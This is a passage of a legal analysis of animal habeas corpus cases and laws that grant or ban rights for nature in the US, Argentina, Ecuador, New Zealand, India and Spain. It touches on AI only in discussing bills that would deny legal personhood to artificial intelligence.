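Hawaii's intermediate appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026. Presiding Judge Hiraoka (2026), in *Summary Disposition Order*, held that "persons" in the state's habeas statute plainly does not include animals, and that the statute entirely replaces the common-law procedure. The legislature adopted the first version of that statute in 1870. If Hiraoka is right, a law written with human prisoners in mind has the same effect as an exclusion law, because it leaves judges no common law of habeas corpus to develop.

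Two judges wrote separately that the group was free to petition the legislature. They said they might sympathise with the elephants but could not ignore the statute. They also thought the state constitution, which restricts the suspension of habeas corpus, did not define habeas corpus more broadly than the legislature had.

The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court accepted the case in its *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) and heard it on November 9 in a school theatre, in front of about 500 pupils. The group's lawyer asked the justices only to declare the elephants, Mari and Vaigai, eligible for a hearing, according to *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026). The court had not yet ruled when *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (Ladao, 2026) covered the argument. A win would not free the elephants, but no American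 court has ever held that habeas corpus can apply to an animal.

### Leaving it to the legislature

Judges in New York, Colorado and Hawaii all told the group to take its case to lawmakers, and even Welch noted that Michigan's legislature could reconsider its animal welfare laws. There are good reasons for this. A court has to explain its decision, and its reasoning applies to later cases, so a ruling for elephants could be used to argue for pigs. A legislature can protect only elephants, exempt some owners and give the rest time to adjust.

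In 2017 New York's legislature banned most entertainment acts involving elephants but exempted accredited zoos. A judge who sent Happy to a sanctuary would have condemned a confinement that lawmakers had chosen to permit.

But the argument is weaker for habeas corpus than for most subjects. DiFiore referred the group to the legislature, yet she conceded that New York's courts ultimately decide how far habeas corpus extends, and she cited an 1875 ruling that no statute can abolish or curtail it. Many of the people judges once helped through habeas corpus also had no vote, so telling them to persuade a legislature would have done little good.

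A refusal on these grounds leaves the legislature as free as before to grant animals a right, refuse one, or do nothing. It also allows a later court to decide that the legislature has had long enough to act. An exclusion law would make that much harder, since a court that has promised to follow the legislature can hardly ignore a law it has passed. The effect would vary between states, though. If New York's courts ever extended habeas corpus to an elephant, the legislature might be unable to withdraw it by ordinary statute. On Hiraoka's reasoning, Hawaii's legislature could.

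### Argentina's cruelty law

Argentine judges have given animals rights with less support from statute. Law 14.346, a short criminal statute passed in 1954, sets a prison term of fifteen days to a year for anyone who mistreats animals or makes them the "victim" of acts of cruelty. It does not make animals persons or let them sue.

The jurist Eugenio Zaffaroni, a member of Argentina's Supreme Court until 2014, argued that the interest this law protects is the animal's own right not to suffer human cruelty. If so, the animal must be capable of holding a right. This argument applies the interest theory of rights to a criminal statute. American states have similar statutes, but DiFiore and the concurring judges in Hawaii drew the opposite conclusion from them. They cited cruelty laws as evidence that the law distinguishes animals from people, and that legislators can protect animals without making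 them persons.

In December 2014 a federal criminal appeals court cited Zaffaroni in declaring Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires zoo, a subject of rights. The very brief ruling did not free her. It only passed her case to the city's courts, although news reports around the world announced that she had won habeas corpus. In October 2015 Judge Elena Liberatori, of the city's courts, also recognised her as a subject of rights and ordered the city to provide suitable conditions. Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

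The chimpanzee Cecilia won habeas corpus. She had been living alone in the Mendoza zoo since her two companions died. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio declared her a nonhuman subject of rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the following year. Mauricio relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment as well as the cruelty law. The order moved Cecilia from one form of captivity to another, a remedy that DiFiore considered incompatible with habeas corpus.

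Justice Hart's question about where this stops is a practical one in Argentina, where the litigation had reached goldfish by 2026. Still, the rulings for Sandra and Cecilia changed less than their language suggests. They do not bind Argentine courts in general, and people there still own, sell and eat animals. The destabilisation that DiFiore predicted has not followed, possibly because so few judges have applied the idea. (Ecuador's Constitutional Court has recognised rights for a monkey called Estrellita, but under a constitution that already gave rights to nature.)

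### What an exclusion law would have changed

The animals lost in New York, Colorado and Michigan without any exclusion law, so such a law would have changed none of those results. American judges were not about to free the elephants. Of the twenty judges who took part at the three states' highest courts, three dissented, and one of them, Welch, wanted only to hear the case.

But a dissent can influence later cases. Fahey's doubts in 2018 came before two dissents in 2022, and in 2026 he was urging the same reasoning on another state's highest court. An exclusion law would have cut this process short by giving judges a reason to dismiss each petition without discussing whether the common law should change.

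Argentina is the better evidence that such a law can matter. Its legislators passed an animal cruelty statute in 1954, and sixty years later judges interpreted it as giving animals rights. If the legislators had written in the statute that it gave animals no rights, they would have ruled out Zaffaroni's interpretation, and Mauricio would have had to rely on the constitution and other laws.

Among the American cases, an exclusion law would have made the most difference in Hawaii, where the justices chose to hear an appeal they could have refused. If the legislature had already declared that animals are not legal persons, the main question would probably have been whether the state constitution's protection of habeas corpus overrode the statute.

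## Ohio and Florida: state laws against rights for rivers and lakes

In 2019 Ohio adopted a law barring legal rights for nature, and Florida did the same in 2020. Judges have since ruled on the kind of local law each legislature wanted to stop, so these states offer a more direct test of a ban than the animal cases do.

Both laws target the rights of nature, the doctrine that rivers, forests or ecosystems hold rights that someone may enforce for them. More than 30 American cities had adopted ordinances recognizing such rights by late 2024, mostly to keep out fracking, according to *Voters Grant Rights to a River in Everett, Washington* (2024), a National Review commentary by an opponent of the doctrine.

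### Toledo's vote and Ohio's budget clause

In August 2014, officials in Toledo, Ohio, told residents not to drink the tap water because pollution in Lake Erie had put unsafe levels of a toxin into the city's supply. The water stayed undrinkable for nearly three days. Residents then campaigned for years to add a Lake Erie Bill of Rights to the city charter, roughly a city's constitution. They collected more than ten thousand signatures, enough to force a special election on February 26, 2019, and the measure won about 60% of the 16,215 votes.

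The amendment gave Lake Erie and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". It gave Toledo's residents rights to a clean and healthy environment and to local self-government. The city or any resident could sue to enforce these rights, and a business or government that infringed one faced a fine, even if it operated outside Toledo. The amendment also declared state laws and state or federal permits invalid in the city if they conflicted with it.

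Drewes Farms Partnership, which grows crops in four counties near Toledo, sued the city the next day. The two sides agreed to a court order suspending the amendment until the lawsuit ended. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Turning the Tides* notes that the amendment therefore never took effect.

Ohio's legislators acted before the judge ruled. Naked Capitalism's *The Battle for Rights of Nature Heats Up in the Great Lakes* (2019) quoted a clause about lawsuits brought by nature, which was in the state budget bill by May 2019. In July, after the budget had passed, The Ohio Star (2019) explained that the clause was a response to the part of Toledo's amendment that let residents sue. The clause took effect on October 17.

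The Ohio Revised Code's *Standing of nature or ecosystem* provides that "Nature or any ecosystem does not have standing" to bring or take part in a case in the courts of common pleas, Ohio's main trial courts. Nobody may sue there on nature's behalf or intervene for it in someone else's case. The clause also forbids suing a person for acting on nature's behalf. State agencies can still enforce the laws on pollution, conservation and wild animals.

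Business groups lobbied for the clause. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association told its members that it had helped secure it. *Defending the Rights of Lake Erie*, by CELDF, a group that campaigns for rights of nature, attributes the clause to a lobbyist for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and describes it as a last-minute insertion. That timing is doubtful, since the clause was public weeks before the budget passed.

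The clause is narrower than a ban on local laws like Toledo's, although CELDF also describes it that way. Its text does not mention cities. A Toledo resident suing over her own right to a healthy environment would arguably not have been acting for the lake, and a prosecutor seeking a fine would have been acting for the city. So part of the amendment might have survived if the clause had been the only obstacle.

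### Why the federal court struck down Toledo's law

Ohio joined *Drewes Farms v. Toledo* on the farm's side. On February 27, 2020, exactly a year after the farm sued, Judge Jack Zouhary of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held the whole amendment invalid. He wrote that it was "not a close call" in the *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020).

His main reason was vagueness. A law violates the US Constitution's guarantee of due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it forbids. Such a law can trap people who had no fair warning, and lets officials enforce it as they please. The Supreme Court had struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against gathering on pavements in a manner "annoying" to passers-by, because people disagree about what is annoying. An appeals court had rejected a township's rule that allowed machines to keep the water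 around docks free of ice only within a "reasonable radius".

Zouhary thought Toledo's amendment was less clear than either of these. It did not explain which conduct infringed a lake's right to flourish, so spreading a little fertiliser, catching a fish or pulling up weeds might break the law. He wrote that the drafters had avoided the hard choices between environmental protection and economic activity, and had used "language that sounds powerful but has no practical meaning". The residents' rights to a healthy environment and to self-government failed for the same reason, and without the three rights the amendment had nothing left to enforce.

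He added that the amendment exceeded the city's powers. Ohio's constitution lets cities govern their own internal affairs, but Lake Erie borders dozens of cities, four states and two countries. State law generally overrides a city law protecting the lake when the two conflict, and Toledo's amendment had tried to reverse that order.

Neither reason depended on the budget clause, and the order never mentions it. The clause was barely relevant, since it restricts lawsuits on nature's behalf in state courts, and *Drewes Farms* was a farm's lawsuit against a city in federal court. The court would almost certainly have reached the same decision if the legislature had done nothing. The journal article *Rights of Nature and the Lake Erie Bill of Rights* says the clause made the amendment unenforceable while the case went on, but the agreed court order had already suspended the amendment.

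The clause would matter more if Toledo tried again. A city can fix a vague law by redrafting it, and Zouhary thought that Toledo probably could pass a valid law against water pollution. He cited Madison, Wisconsin, which restricted phosphorus fertilisers and successfully defended its ordinance in court. Suppose Toledo set a precise limit on phosphorus within the city and let the lake sue anyone who exceeded it. The limit might well be valid, but the clause would bar the lake from Ohio's trial courts. The city could still enforce the limit in its own name, so people living near the lake would lose fairly little.

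The clause also has no force outside Ohio. In 2025 a New York legislator proposed rights for the Great Lakes, including Lake Erie, and for all of New York's waterways, according to National Review's *“Great Lakes and State Waters Bill of Rights” Legislation Introduced* (2025).

### Florida's ban and the Orange County lakes

Florida's legislators acted before a local vote, rather than in response to one as Ohio's had. Florida's ban was part of the Clean Waterways Act, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in the summer of 2020. Blaise Ingoglia, then a Republican state representative, led the effort, according to Florida Politics' *Floridians have no right to bodies of water free of pollution*.

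Florida's ban restricted what cities and counties could enact, whereas Ohio had restricted who could appear in court. In Florida, a local law may not give "any legal rights" to plants, animals, bodies of water or other parts of nature unless state law already counts them as persons or political subdivisions. It also may not give people "specific rights relating to the natural environment" unless state law authorises those rights or the state constitution specifically grants them.

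Speak Up Wekiva, an environmental group, challenged the ban twice that summer, first in federal court and then in state court. It dropped both cases before either judge ruled on the ban. In *Secretary Valenstein's Motion to Dismiss Complaint and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2021), the Florida Department of Environmental Protection accused the group of shopping for a sympathetic judge. It also argued that, under Florida's rules, dropping the second case counted as losing it, which would have barred the group from raising the same claims again.

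On November 3, 2020, 89% of voters in Orange County, which includes Orlando, approved a charter amendment giving rights to every body of water in the county. Inside Climate News' *Two Lakes, Two Streams and a Marsh Filed a Lawsuit in Florida* reports that the voters seemed unaware of the state ban. The amendment gave the waters a right to exist, to flow, to be protected from pollution and to maintain a healthy ecosystem. It also gave citizens a right to clean water and let them sue to enforce both sets of rights.

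Six days after the vote, the developer Beachline South Residential applied for a permit to dredge and fill about 63 acres of wetlands in the county for houses and shops. On April 26, 2021, two lakes, two streams and a marsh sued Beachline and the state's environmental department (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, *Florida (USA) Court Case*, 2026). Charles O'Neal, the president of Speak Up Wekiva, sued alongside them. The complaint alleged that the development would cut off clean water to the lakes, streams and marsh, and that its roads would drain polluted stormwater into the streams. In *First U.S. "Rights of Nature" Enforcement Case Filed* (2021), the Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights presented the suit as the first American case to enforce the rights of nature.

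Judge Paetra Brownlee dismissed the case in July 2022. The lakes appealed, and Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal ruled against them on January 19, 2024, in *Wilde Cypress Branch v. Hamilton* (2024). The opinion is barely three pages long because the state ban made the question simple. Florida's counties have no authority over a subject that the legislature has preempted. The statute forbids a county charter to recognise rights in a body of water, and Orange County's charter did so. The amendment was therefore invalid, and without it the lakes had no legal basis for suing.

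The plaintiffs also argued that the ban was unconstitutional. The judges rejected this argument along with the rest of the appeal, but explained only their reasoning on preemption.

The ban decided this case, but the lakes might have lost even without it. The department had argued that nobody had suffered an injury yet because Beachline had no permit, that the plaintiffs should have gone through the permit process first, and that a specialist agency should decide such technical questions. These objections would probably have delayed the lawsuit rather than ended it, since campaigners could have sued again once the department granted a permit. A harder question was whether a county charter could stop a development that the state had approved under its own laws. Without the ban, Orange County's lawyers could have argued that it could, though they might have lost.

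### Titusville's right to clean water

The ban's effect is clearer in Titusville, a city on Florida's east coast, because campaigners there won in the trial court. In late 2020, 7.2 million gallons of sewage spilled into the lagoon beside the city. Two years later, nearly 83% of voters approved a charter amendment giving residents a right to clean water. The city government didn't want to adopt it and asked a judge to declare that state law preempted it.

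The campaigners had framed their measure as a right for people. *Judge agrees with voters* (2023), by WWALS, a group that supported the measure, calls it "purely for human rights to clean water". The trial judge, George Paulk, agreed that the ban did not apply. In November 2023 he ordered Titusville to adopt the amendment, as Central Florida Public Media's *Titusville fails to thwart a voter-approved "right to clean water"* (2023) reported.

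A year later Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal reversed him in *City of Titusville v. Speak Up Titusville, Inc* (2024). The judges found that the amendment broke both parts of the ban. It let residents sue "in the name of the Waters of Titusville", which implied that the waters had rights. It also gave residents themselves a specific right relating to the environment, and the judges knew of nothing in Florida's constitution or general law that authorised it.

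Florida law already lets citizens ask a court for an injunction to enforce environmental rules, so the campaigners answered the second point by arguing that a right to stop pollution was nothing new. The judges replied that enforcing existing rules is different from having a right to water "free" of pollution, which no statute guarantees. The amendment also let residents claim money to restore damaged waters, which existing law does not.

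The court called the campaigners' goal "admirable" and acknowledged their overwhelming support, but held that judges cannot rewrite what the legislature enacted. In January 2025 the campaigners asked it to reconsider, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Clean water advocates in Titusville ask court to rethink latest ruling* (2025).

Paulk's ruling suggests that, without the ban, at least one Florida city would have had an enforceable right to clean water for some time. The right might not have lasted, because Titusville had also argued that the state's environmental laws implicitly preempted the amendment, and the appeals court did not need to decide that question.

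The second part of Florida's ban mattered because it also blocked a right for residents. If the state had forbidden only rights for nature, Titusville's campaigners could have deleted the words about suing in the name of the waters and kept the residents' right. Ohio's clause has no equivalent, since it applies only to people who sue on behalf of nature.

### Amending the constitution instead of repealing the ban

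Since a constitution outranks a statute, Florida's campaigners could get around the ban by amending the state constitution. They proposed such an amendment in June 2020, before any court had applied the ban. Kauffman and colleagues write that this version gave all of Florida's waters rights to exist, flow and be free from pollution. By 2023 WWALS was describing the proposed amendment, like Titusville's, as purely a human right to clean water.

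This route is slow because Florida's campaigners must collect hundreds of thousands of signatures to put an amendment on the ballot, and then win 60% of a statewide vote. In December 2024 the Titusville judges still found no right to clean water in the constitution.

Either state's legislature could repeal its ban by an ordinary vote, but campaigners in Florida and Ohio seem to have made little effort to secure repeal. That may be sensible, because they would have to persuade the same legislature that had just ruled out their idea, and in Ohio they would also face the manufacturers who helped to get the ban passed. Ohio's ban was still in force at the end of 2025.

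### What people can still take to court

Neither ban weakened the rules on pollution. Ohio's agencies can still prosecute polluters, and the state's ban does not stop people from suing over their own injuries. CELDF complains that Ohio also restricted nuisance lawsuits against large livestock farms in 2019, but legislators did that through a separate provision.

Florida citizens can still get an injunction against someone who breaks an environmental rule, and the loser may have to pay the winner's legal fees. In the Orange County case, the department noted that people could also ask for a hearing on a permit if the development would affect their "substantial interests".

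These remedies don't cover everything that the local laws would have. Suppose a developer has a valid permit to fill in a marsh and meets every condition. A citizen cannot enforce a rule that the developer hasn't broken, and a resident who lives miles away may have no interest that the project affects. Under Orange County's charter, someone could have sued on the marsh's behalf because the project would end its existence. The ban prevents such lawsuits and keeps cities and counties from finding out how they would work in practice.

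### Everett, and a Washington bill that included AI

Washington State had no exclusion law when voters in Everett gave rights to the Snohomish River's watershed, so their initiative shows what can happen without one. It passed on November 5, 2024, by 56.7% to 43.3%, according to My Everett News' *Everett Initiative Providing Legal Rights to Snohomish River Didn’t Hold Up* (2025). The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Everett (USA) Ordinance* explains that the watershed gained the right to "exist, regenerate, and flourish" within the city. Residents, companies and city agencies could sue on its behalf, and anyone who violated its rights would have to pay for restoration.

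Local developers and a builders' association sued over the initiative in January 2025, as The Herald's *Developers challenge Snohomish River Watershed legal rights* (2025) reported. They objected that people could sue on the river's behalf without scientific certainty that anything had harmed it. According to KUOW's *Can a watershed have legal rights?*, the city government sided with the builders, leaving the nonprofit Standing for Nature to defend the initiative.

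In November 2025, Judge Jennifer Langbehn struck down the Everett initiative giving legal rights to the Snohomish River watershed because it went beyond what voters can do through a local initiative. She relied on an earlier case from Spokane, described in The Herald's *Judge invalidates legal rights for Snohomish River approved by voters* (2025). Campaigners there had proposed giving residents a right to approve zoning changes and a right to use and preserve the local river's water, and Washington's Supreme Court held that this exceeded the initiative power. *Court strikes down Everett initiative giving legal rights to Snohomish River Watershed* (2025), by BIAW, a builders' group that joined the lawsuit, summarises the limits: a local initiative must be legislative in nature, and it cannot conflict with higher law or take over powers that the state has given to local governments.

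Standing for Nature said it would appeal. Its lawyer complained that, without the initiative, people can go to court for the river only if they prove a personal injury. But conservation groups do sometimes meet Washington's test for standing. In February 2026, a state appeals court let several of them sue officials for failing to protect the habitat of the western gray squirrel, according to Friends of the Columbia Gorge (2026).

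An exclusion law decided the result in only one of the three states, Florida. Everett and Toledo lost because of ordinary limits on local lawmaking or unclear drafting. A ban still has practical value to its supporters. Everett's developers spent most of a year in court and may have to defend their win on appeal, while a developer in Florida can now cite one sentence in a statute and two appeals court rulings.

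In February 2025, while the developers' lawsuit was pending, State Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill to ban legal personhood for nonhuman entities throughout Washington. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that Abell called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". BillTrack50 lists no action after the bill went to a House committee on February 27, so the bill played no part in Langbehn's decision.

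The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2029* (2025) would forbid courts, agencies and the legislature itself from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing. Artificial intelligence is first on the list and bodies of water are third. The list also includes land, plants, animals, weather and "astronomical objects".

The bill might not have stopped an initiative like Everett's. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of a natural person or another legal person. Everett's initiative gave the watershed rights but no obligations, so its defenders could have argued that the watershed wasn't a legal person under that definition. Florida's ban avoids this problem because it forbids "any legal rights" and doesn't mention personhood.

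Abell's bill lists AI because it reuses the wording of Utah's law, as bills in several other states do. The report behind *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* concludes that the first bills denying AI personhood, from 2022 to 2024, were largely a reaction to the rights of nature, and that AI became the main subject of such bills only from 2025. The dispute in Everett was about salmon, water pollution and building permits, but a legislator who wanted to vote against rights for rivers would also have had to vote against personhood for AI.

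## Ecuador, New Zealand and Spain: laws that gave nature rights

Ohio and Florida passed early laws to rule out rights for nature, while Ecuador, New Zealand and Spain passed early laws to grant them. If passing a law early were enough to bind later lawmakers, the grants should be about as hard to undo as the bans.

The grants differ a lot in legal rank. Ecuador wrote nature's rights into its constitution, while New Zealand and Spain passed ordinary statutes. In India, judges made two rivers legal persons without a statute, and a higher court suspended the ruling within four months.

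### Ecuador's slow start

In September 2008 about 64% of Ecuador's voters approved a new constitution that gave rights to nature, or Pacha Mama (an Andean name for Mother Earth). Article 71 gives nature the right to exist and to maintain and regenerate its life cycles. Any person or community can ask the authorities to enforce that right without showing a personal injury. Article 72 adds a right to restoration, in addition to any compensation owed to people. Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could drive species to extinction, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles.

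At first these articles changed little. In 2011 a provincial court ruled in favour of the Vilcabamba River because the provincial government had been dumping rubble from a road-widening project in the water. The couple who sued for the river later complained that the government did little of the clean-up. In 2013 a judge rejected a challenge to Mirador, a huge open-pit copper mine, reasoning that the mine served the public interest while the campaigners were pursuing a private one, and the mine opened in 2019.

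At that point, there was a good case that the rights were symbolic. But in 2019 nine new judges joined the Constitutional Court, which can select cases from lower courts and use them to set binding precedents.

### A cloud forest and a monkey

Los Cedros is a cloud forest of about 6,400 hectares in northern Ecuador, which the government declared protected in 1994. In 2017 the mining ministry gave Enami, the state mining company, two concessions there. They covered about two-thirds of the forest, according to Common Dreams (2021). The environment ministry then approved the first stage of exploration with a permit meant for projects with low environmental impact.

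The municipality of Cotacachi sued in November 2018. A local judge dismissed the case eight days later, calling it a purely administrative matter. In 2019 a provincial court set the permit aside, but only because the government had not consulted nearby communities. The provincial judges did not examine several of the municipality's other claims, so the Constitutional Court of Ecuador took up the case itself, according to its *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021).

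In November 2021, Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that the mining permits for Los Cedros violated the rights of nature. Seven judges voted for the ruling and two abstained, according to Inside Climate News' *Ecuador’s High Court Affirms Constitutional Protections for the Rights of Nature*. The court revoked the permits because Article 73 of the constitution requires the state to take precautions against extinction. It also held that nature's rights apply throughout the country, not only in protected areas, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

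The provincial court had already set the permit aside because of the missing consultation, but the government could have fixed that by consulting the communities and issuing the permit again. Consultation could not resolve the Constitutional Court's objection, which was to mining in that forest. The 2008 articles on nature's rights probably made the result more likely and the ban on mining firmer, though without them the judges might still have relied on people's rights to water and a healthy environment, which the ruling also discusses at length.

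The ruling has affected other mines too. In 2023 the same provincial court stopped Llurimagua, a planned copper mine in the same canton, citing nature's rights and a lack of consultation. But Ecuador still allows mining elsewhere. Verfassungsblog (2021) also noted that the earlier ruling left unclear whether all similar forests have the same rights or whether judges would decide forest by forest.

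The court soon extended nature's rights to individual animals. In 2019 officials seized Estrellita, a woolly monkey, from a librarian who had kept her at home for 18 years. They sent her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian, who didn't know Estrellita had died, asked a court for habeas corpus to get her back. In January 2022 the Constitutional Court held that wild animals have rights under Article 71. It found that people had violated Estrellita's rights by taking her from the wild, and that officials had violated them again by moving her without assessing her needs.

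The ruling came too late to help Estrellita, but the court ordered the environment ministry to write rules for handling captive wild animals and told the country's ombudsman to draft an animal rights bill. The court did not put animals on the same footing as people, and it accepted that people may eat them.

In 2008, Ecuador's voters approved rights for nature in general terms, in articles that don't mention rights for individual animals. Fourteen years later, judges used those rights to give officials new duties. An inclusion law can therefore bind later governments to more than its drafters intended.

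### The 2025 vote on Ecuador's constitution

Ecuador's grant of rights to nature is legally hard to reverse. The constitution allows partial changes by two routes, but neither may restrict constitutional rights. Abolishing the rights of nature would therefore probably require a constituent assembly. Voters must agree to convene one and then approve its draft.

On November 16, 2025, President Daniel Noboa asked Ecuador's voters to convene an assembly to rewrite the constitution, and nearly 62% voted no. Inside Climate News' *Ecuador’s Voters Protect Rights of Nature, Reject Proposal to Rewrite Constitution* judged that a rewrite would probably have ended the rights of nature. Democracy International's *Ecuadorians reject constitutional changes that put pioneering environmental protections at risk* reported that many Ecuadorians saw that danger.

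Voters turned down all four of Noboa's proposals that day, however, so the result doesn't show that they were voting for rivers and forests. According to International IDEA's *Ecuadorians vote ‘no’ in referendum and popular consultation* (2025), 60.8% opposed allowing foreign military bases, 58.3% opposed ending public funding for political parties, and 53.7% opposed shrinking the National Assembly. Martínez-Moscoso (2025), in *The People’s Verdict*, describes a campaign marked by Noboa's conflict with the Constitutional Court, disputes over security and a wider fear of losing rights.

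The vote does show the advantage of putting a provision in a constitution. Noboa could not ask voters to reopen the constitution without putting everything else in it at risk, including provisions with far more supporters than Article 71. But a legislature can repeal a ban like Florida's without touching any other law.

A government can still weaken nature's rights without amending the law. In July 2025 Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, announced that the environment ministry would merge with the ministry responsible for energy and mining. The articles on nature's rights stayed the same, but the merger put the officials who apply them in a ministry that also promotes mining.

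### How New Zealand's guardians work

New Zealand has no constitution that ranks above its statutes, so its parliament can repeal any law by a simple majority. It has made three natural features legal persons, each as part of settling a claim against the government by Māori, the country's Indigenous people.

Te Urewera is a forest of 821 square miles and the homeland of the Tūhoe people. The government had run it as a national park, and Tūhoe wanted it back. In 2010 the prime minister refused to give them ownership, but the two sides eventually agreed that neither would own the forest. Under a 2014 Act quoted in *Whanganui Personhood* (2017), Te Urewera has "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person" and holds the title to itself.

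The Whanganui River followed in 2017, and the mountain Taranaki Maunga, with its surrounding peaks, in 2025. Each law names the people who act for the new legal person:

| Legal person | Who acts for it | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera (2014) | A board, at first of eight and now of nine | At first four each; now Tūhoe choose six and the government three |
| Te Awa Tupua, the Whanganui River (2017) | Two people, who together hold an office called Te Pou Tupua | The river's iwi (tribes) nominate one and the government the other |
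| Te Kāhui Tupua, the Taranaki peaks (2025) | A group of eight | The Taranaki iwi choose four and the government four |

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* declares the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, to be a legal person. It then transfers the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river and forbids anyone to sell or mortgage them.

A river can't sign documents or attend hearings, so an office called Te Pou Tupua does this in its name. In *First Te Pou Tupua appointed*, Finlayson and Albert (2017) announced the first two holders of the office, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira. Holders must act in the river's interests and are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. A separate group of up to 17 people writes a strategy for the river. It includes representatives of councils, iwi, farmers, tourism businesses and Genesis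 Energy, a power company whose hydroelectric scheme diverts water from the river's headwaters.

The law also creates duties for everyone else who makes official decisions about the river. Decision-makers acting under one list of Acts must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and its four intrinsic values, one of which is that the river and its people are inseparable. Those acting under a second list need only have "particular regard" to them. Written decisions must explain how the decision-maker complied.

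These duties are limited. Officials may treat the river's status as the deciding factor, but they do not have to. The law creates no rights to water and does not change existing private property rights or permits. A company that wants to take water from the river or discharge into it does not need Te Pou Tupua's consent, although the council may have to treat Te Pou Tupua as an affected party. Te Pou Tupua may, however, be able to refuse building on the riverbed, because the river now owns much of it.

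In practice, the river's status has mostly changed who takes part in decisions and how. The project to rebuild Whanganui's port, for example, adopted the river's four values as its guiding principles. No court seems to have stopped a major project because the river is a legal person. The Act preserved all existing permits, including Genesis Energy's.

Te Urewera's board has more direct control because it governs the land itself. Its management plan describes the task as managing people for the benefit of the land. In 2022 Tūhoe's governing body began demolishing old huts in the forest, but a member of Tūhoe won a High Court order halting the work. The huts had been part of a public park for decades, and the national park's former managers probably wouldn't have decided to demolish them. The order shows that courts supervise guardians much as they do other public bodies.

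### Why repeal would be costly in New Zealand

Whanganui Māori had fought for recognition of their relationship with the river since the 1870s. The NZ Herald reported that the 2017 settlement included $80 million in compensation, $30 million for the river's health and $1 million to set up the legal framework. In return, the law settled their historical claims over the river. If parliament took away the river's personhood but still treated those claims as settled, it would be withdrawing part of what Whanganui Māori received for settling them.

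Later laws also build on the earlier ones. The New Zealand Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, introduced to settle land claims around the river, has a clause for parcels that may include riverbed now owned by the river. A legislator who wanted to undo the 2017 Act would have to work out who owned the riverbed and rewrite provisions like this one.

The approach has kept its political support. The Taranaki law passed in January 2025 with no votes against it, under a conservative coalition that was cutting back other policies for Māori. Legislators amended the Whanganui Act in July 2026, but only to update a reference in a list of other laws that apply to the river.

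These laws are hard to repeal largely because they settle claims. The effect of granting personhood is less clear. If the Crown had given the riverbed to an iwi trust instead, taking it back would be about as hard, because that too would break a settlement. A law that made a river a person without settling anyone's claim would not have the same protection.

### Two Indian rivers

On March 20, 2017, the day the Whanganui Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. The lawsuit was about people encroaching on public land and a dispute over shared resources with a neighbouring state. Although nobody had asked for personhood, the judges granted it, drawing on Indian precedents that treat Hindu deities as legal persons, and appointed three officials to act as the rivers' parents.

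New Zealand had spent years negotiating who would speak for the Whanganui River, who would own its bed and which existing permits would remain valid. The Uttarakhand High Court settled almost none of these questions for the rivers it declared legal persons. Uttarakhand's government asked the Supreme Court whether the state would have to pay if one of the rivers flooded someone's house, and how officials from one state could act for rivers that run through several. The Supreme Court stayed the ruling on July 7, 2017, and seems never to have lifted the stay.

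When judges grant rights to nature, a higher court can quickly end them with one order, and no legislator has to vote. But some judicial grants are more secure. In November 2016 Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised rights for the Atrato River, basing them on the rights to life, health, water and culture of the communities along its banks. No higher court could stay the ruling, because the Constitutional Court was the country's highest on constitutional questions. The ruling also gave the government specific orders to carry out.

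### Spain's citizens' initiative

The Mar Menor, on Spain's southeastern coast, is Europe's largest saltwater lagoon. Farm fertiliser and livestock waste have polluted it for decades. In 2016 an algal bloom turned the water into what Spaniards called "green soup", and in 2019 and 2021 large numbers of fish suffocated and washed ashore.

Teresa Vicente, a philosopher of law at the University of Murcia, led a campaign to make the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person. Spanish citizens can put a bill before parliament if they collect 500,000 signatures, and the campaign collected 639,826, according to *El Mar Menor y sus derechos* (Grodira and Siyez, 2026). Parliament passed the law in September 2022, and only the far-right party Vox opposed it.

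The lagoon and its catchment gained the rights to exist, to evolve naturally, and to be protected, conserved and restored. The preamble, published in the official gazette, BOE (2022), argues that science shows people are part of nature, so the law should treat natural entities as holders of rights.

Three bodies, together called the Tutoría, look after the lagoon. A committee of representatives has three members from the national government, three from the region of Murcia and seven citizens, who at first came from the campaign. A monitoring commission, whose members the law calls guardians, has delegates from eight municipalities and groups such as farmers, fishers, unions and environmentalists. A committee of unpaid scientists advises both.

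Spain lets any person or company go to court in the lagoon's name and recover the full cost of the case if they win, whereas New Zealand gives two people the job of representing the Whanganui. Under Spain's law, inactive guardians cannot prevent a lawsuit, but nobody controls which lawsuits people bring on the lagoon's behalf.

### The constitutional challenge

Fifty-two Vox deputies challenged the law, but Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it by seven votes to five in *Sentencia 142/2024* (2024). The deputies argued that only human beings have dignity, and that giving a lagoon rights put it on the same level as humans. The majority answered that legal personality is different from human personality. In its view, the law strengthened human dignity, because people can live decently only in a healthy environment.

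Vox also objected that the lagoon's rights were too vague. An American judge had struck down Toledo's rights for Lake Erie on that ground, and the Spanish wording is not much more precise. But the Spanish majority pointed out that the law creates no new offences or penalties. To decide whether someone has violated the lagoon's rights, a judge has to look at the rest of Spanish law. Toledo's amendment had set its own fines for violators.

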